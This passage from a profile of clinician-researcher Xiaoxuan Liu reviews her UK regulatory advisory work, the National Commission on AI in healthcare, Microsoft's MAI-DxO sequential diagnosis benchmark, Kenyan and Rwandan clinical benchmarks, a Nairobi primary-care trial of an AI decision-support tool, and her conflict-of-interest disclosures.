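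Describing a gap in a dataset does not fill it. If a dataset has no information on ethnicity, nobody can use it to test the software by ethnicity, even if the omission is clearly documented. Documenting the gap is useful when a buyer or regulator responds by asking for better evidence or limiting where the product can be used.

### Advice to regulators and governments

The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), covers AI as a medical device, which is software that the law regulates because of its medical purpose. Two STANDING Together authors worked there. Liu has also worked directly with the agency, according to her University of Birmingham profile, which lists this work and the algorithmic audit together as work on safety.

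Liu has held an advisory role on the board of the AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme in which developers and regulators test AI medical devices together to find gaps in the rules. Liu has also advised the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service, which explains the rules to developers and NHS staff.

Her work for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) concerned whether products that are legal to sell are also worth paying for. NICE advises the NHS on this question, and its evidence standards for digital health technologies describe the evidence that a product should have. The university profile lists the creation of these standards among Liu's research and describes it as a collaboration with Imperial College London and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

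The profile also credits her with contributions to reports for the World Health Organization, the G7, the Department of Health and Social Care, and the NHS AI Lab, a government programme for bringing AI into the health service, but it does not give the reports' titles or describe her role in each. "Contributions" could mean writing a chapter or commenting on a draft, so the list is better evidence of how widely governments have consulted her than of her influence on their policies.

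The University of Birmingham made Liu a 125th Anniversary Fellow in August 2024 and links the appointment to the policy work in these reports. This is consistent with the rest of Liu's output, much of which has been guidance for other people to use.

### The National Commission

Denniston has had the more prominent role in UK regulation. Denniston became chair of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body that the MHRA set up in September 2025 to recommend a new set of rules. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) listed 12 core members in April 2026, and Liu was not among them. It also names the organisations in the Commission's working groups, but not the individual members. The organisations include the University of Birmingham and Microsoft AI, where Liu now works, but many other people at either could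 have taken part.

The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission wants the MHRA to authorise new AI in stages, with each system closely monitored and tightly limited until it has performed well in real use. The Commission also recommends monitoring AI devices throughout their use, letting the public look up a particular device's safety record, and strengthening the MHRA's enforcement powers. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Implementing them will take longer, and new enforcement powers will probably need legislation.

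Some of this resembles Liu and Denniston's 2022 proposal for repeated audits after a system enters use. Denniston's position makes some influence likely. But by 2022 the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists had already recommended that imaging departments appoint a radiologist to audit their AI regularly, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that the Commission drew on Liu's work.

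The hip software shows both the appeal of the Commission's plan and its main difficulty. A supervised first stage at Stanford could have revealed, before many patients were harmed, that the software was missing a quarter of fractures. But someone would have had to find out which patients had a fracture and compare that with the software's output. They would also have had to examine the errors one by one to discover the problem with abnormal bones, because the average looked fine. Jennifer Dixon, a Commission member who heads the Health Foundation, a charity, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the "capacity, skills and systems" for this kind of monitoring. Liu and colleagues had raised the same worry four years earlier, when they noted that few clinicians had the right training.

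## Apple, Microsoft AI and the present academic posts

Liu now works at Microsoft AI, which makes consumer products such as Copilot. Her BMJ Future Health conference biography, *Xiao Liu*, describes her as Health Research Lead at Microsoft AI, an associate professor at the University of Birmingham and a deputy editor of *NEJM AI*, a journal from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Her University of Birmingham staff profile, *Xiaoxuan Liu*, dates from August 2024 or later and lists the same associate professorship and an honorary post as a clinician scientist. In September 2026 the NEJM AI podcast described her as affiliated with the university and Microsoft AI.

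Before joining Microsoft, Liu was a health scientist at Apple. She worked there at some point before August 2024, when her Birmingham fellowship began, but her start date is unclear. The disclosure in Alderman and colleagues gives her title as Health Studies Scientist and indicates that she had left by December 2024.

She probably joined Microsoft between late 2024 and June 2025. The company started its consumer health team at the end of 2024, and a slide in its post *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 30 June 2025) lists her as Health Research Lead.

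### The sequential diagnosis study

The company post announced a study by 15 Microsoft AI researchers, including Liu. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) wanted a harder test than the usual exam question, which presents all the relevant facts at once with a list of answers. In practice, a doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop.

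They took 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 and turned each into a game. The player, a doctor or an AI system, sees two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near the tonsils that antibiotics have not helped. The player can then ask a question, order a test or commit to one diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case and releases only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the real doctors never did, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case. In early trials it answered "not available" instead, and players could tell from this that they were on the wrong track.

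Another model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be much the same.

Every test also has a virtual cost, taken from the 2023 price list of a large American health system, and each round of questions counts as a $300 visit. These costs discourage players from ordering every test.

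Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), makes one language model act as a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and the second picks tests to tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to poor-value tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, treated antibiotics as the likely cause of the illness, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser, confirmed it with a test for toxic alcohols, and spent $795.

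| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

King and Nori open their post with the 85% figure and the claim that the system is also more cost-effective than doctors. The 85.5% version cost nearly two and a half times as much per case as the doctors did, while the budgeted version cost less than they did, but a reader could easily conclude from the opening that one version was both the most accurate and cheaper. The claim holds for the cost of each correct diagnosis, which was about $8,400 for the most accurate version and $14,900 for the doctors.

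Most of the accuracy came from o3. Adding a single panel raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, which could be chance, and cut the cost by 40%. The panel helped weaker models more.

The AI systems were tested on all 304 cases and the doctors on only the newest 56, but this did not favour the AI systems, which tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 were also published after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

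The 20% is a poor guide to how doctors perform at work. Seventeen of the 21 doctors worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and they spent about 12 minutes on each case. The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive, and a family doctor would normally refer these patients to a specialist. The doctors had no colleagues to consult, and the researchers barred them from using search engines and other online sources because the answers were on the internet. The ban was sensible, but it meant that the study compared AI with what a generalist can remember. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether a whole hospital team would be a better comparison.

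A more serious limit is that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. The study therefore could not measure false alarms, which Liu's 2019 review had treated as half of diagnostic accuracy. The benchmark would not show whether a system that is good at finding rare diseases also recommends biopsies for people with bad colds.

The made-up test results are harder to assess. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight and found none that gave away the diagnosis. But an invented result can still be clearer than a real one. In the example that Nori and colleagues print in full, the gatekeeper, which had access to the correct diagnosis, made up biopsy and leg x-ray results that pointed strongly to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood-cell disorder. Real biopsies can be inconclusive. The doctors being tested used the same gatekeeper, so this affects the absolute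 scores more than the comparison, although clearer results would most help those who ordered the right tests.

The judge was also o3, the model behind the best system, so its grading may have been biased towards its own answers. Microsoft's doctors checked its grading of 112 diagnoses and disagreed with five of the grades, four of which they thought too strict.

King and Nori described the system as a research demonstration that was not approved for clinical use, and said Microsoft was arranging tests with health organisations. The researchers wrote in the September 2025 version of the paper that they were submitting the work for peer review and looking into releasing the benchmark.

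A separate Harvard-led study has since tested 21 models without an orchestrator on 29 standard cases. The models included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and the study scored each stage of their reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, according to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*. Overall scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, and the models did worst at listing possible diagnoses, as the title of HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* indicates. Microsoft's judge marked only the final answer, so it could not have detected this weakness, and the two sets of scores are not comparable.

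### Questions from Kenyan nurses

Liu's work with Denniston and PATH, an international health organisation, is about much more ordinary medicine. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) started with 7,606 vignettes, or short patient descriptions, written by 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties. Fifty-one Kenyan doctors wrote answers by hand, as if advising the nurse. More than half of the doctors had under a year's experience, which is common among those who supervise nurses in Kenya's public clinics.

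The team drew 507 vignettes and gave them to five language models: GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. Six experienced family physicians, working in pairs, rated the answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) in 11 areas without being told who or what had written them. The models scored higher in nine areas and about the same in the other two.

| Area | Doctors | Range of the five models |
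|---|---|---|
| Leaving out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Following guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Limiting how severe any harm could be | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Leaving out irrelevant material | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Avoiding demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The largest gap, on omissions, is the most open to doubt. The doctors' median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. A doctor who tells a nurse to give the first dose and refer the child leaves out much that the nurse already knows. The models were told to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and Mwaniki and colleagues accept that the two tasks were not equivalent. They point out that the longer answers did not score worse for irrelevant material, but the raters did not judge whether a busy nurse could find the important line among a thousand words.

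The raters may also have guessed where an answer came from by its length and style, despite the blinding. They often disagreed, with a weighted kappa that ranged by area from 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors' answers and from -0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every answer gets a 4 or a 5, as the models' did, so these figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. Random disagreement could not produce a gap of almost two points because it would largely average out over 500 vignettes, but a shared preference for long, orderly answers would not average out.

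I don't think length explains the whole gap, and neither do Mwaniki and colleagues. Before drawing the sample, they removed 231 poor or incomplete answers by doctors, which should have narrowed the gap.

Vignettes cannot show how the models would perform in a clinic, mainly because they don't measure whether patients get better or worse. Whoever writes a vignette has also already selected the facts, and neither the doctor nor the model can examine the patient or ask another question. Advice that follows the guideline may be useless if the clinic has run out of the drug or the patient cannot afford it, and some of the doctors' low marks may reflect sensible adjustments for such problems.

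A similar study in Rwanda used questions from community health workers, who provide basic care where doctors are scarce. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from 101 of these workers and compared five models with local clinicians on a sample. The best model, Gemini-2, outscored local general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points out of 5, and the models did only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda. But this study was also a benchmark, and the trial that followed in Kenya tested AI with clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, so its results may not carry over to community health workers.

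### A trial in 16 clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi owned by Penda Health, a private company. Liu and Denniston helped design and supervise the trial. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use their electronic records with or without a tool called AI Consult. The tool read what the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

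The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the AI, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show a benefit.

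The raw figures lean slightly against the AI but the adjusted ones lean towards it, probably because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. If some clinics have more treatment failures than others, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. Adjusting for this is right, but the estimate then depends more on the statistical model than it would if each clinic had contributed evenly to both groups.

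The team had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions.

The clearest improvement was in the officers' notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% greater with the AI. However, the officers could copy the tool's text into the notes, so a better note does not always mean a better decision. Antibiotic prescribing for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure did not measurably change. The title of the University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician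 decisions in real-world primary care trial*, therefore goes further than the evidence. In the same announcement, Bilal Mateen of PATH, the trial's senior author, more cautiously called the result "reassuring but also sobering".

The effect may have been small because officers did not take much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed 195 in full, 573 in part and 232 not at all, and the experts thought the officers' choice was justified in only 28% of cases. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*, an earlier review of such a tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, had found much the same in 2024. The tool's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of 1,469 records, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%.

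Agweyu and colleagues mostly did well in reporting the trial under CONSORT-AI. They published the full prompt and disclosed that a configuration error had briefly given some officers in the comparison group access to the tool. The model version is less clear, although CONSORT-AI includes an item on software versions to prevent such doubt. They describe the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began on 22 April, so either the model changed in the first weeks of the trial or the label is imprecise.

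### The doctor's role in 2018 and 2026

Liu's 2018 essay with Keane and Denniston was about preparing young doctors to work alongside AI. She discussed the future of doctors again in an interview for the NEJM AI Grand Rounds podcast on 16 September 2026, when she was working for a developer. According to NEJM AI's summary, she expects medical knowledge to become so easy to obtain that the doctor's job becomes more personal, with doctors accompanying patients through uncertainty, failed treatment, decline and recovery.

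King and Nori, writing for Microsoft, similarly say that doctors have to build trust and handle ambiguity in ways that AI is not set up to do. The Kenyan trial offers little evidence for or against this. Consultations had a median length of 11 minutes with and without the AI, and patients were equally satisfied, but the tool was designed to improve decisions, not to free up time for conversation.

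Liu also said in the interview that seeing product development from inside a company had changed her understanding of how AI gets into use. She hopes that AI will find new biomarkers, types of disease and patterns of response to treatment that medicine's present categories miss. Testing such findings would be a harder version of the problem from her doctorate. If software divided uveitis into two diseases that no specialist had ever told apart, there would be no reference test for the division. The summary describes the challenge as staying rigorous without letting familiar methods block a real discovery.

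### Disclosures

Liu's jobs overlap, and her BMJ Future Health speaker biography publicly lists the Microsoft post, the deputy editorship and her advice to the MHRA on AI medical devices together. The biography does not cover when she would step aside from a decision, but speakers' biographies rarely do.

Liu's disclosures vary from paper to paper. In 2024 she reported her past job at Apple and funding from bodies including the MHRA, NICE and Hardian Health, a consultancy, according to Alderman and colleagues. Nori and colleagues list her under Microsoft AI and thank NEJM Group, the publisher of *NEJM AI*, for permission to use the cases. In the Kenyan trial her only affiliation is the University of Birmingham. The trial's competing-interests statement covers two authors' stock options in Penda Health and the free computing credits and technical advice that OpenAI gave Penda. The other authors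 declare no competing interests, and the statement does not mention Microsoft. The statement alone does not establish what Liu told the journal or what the journal required her to declare.
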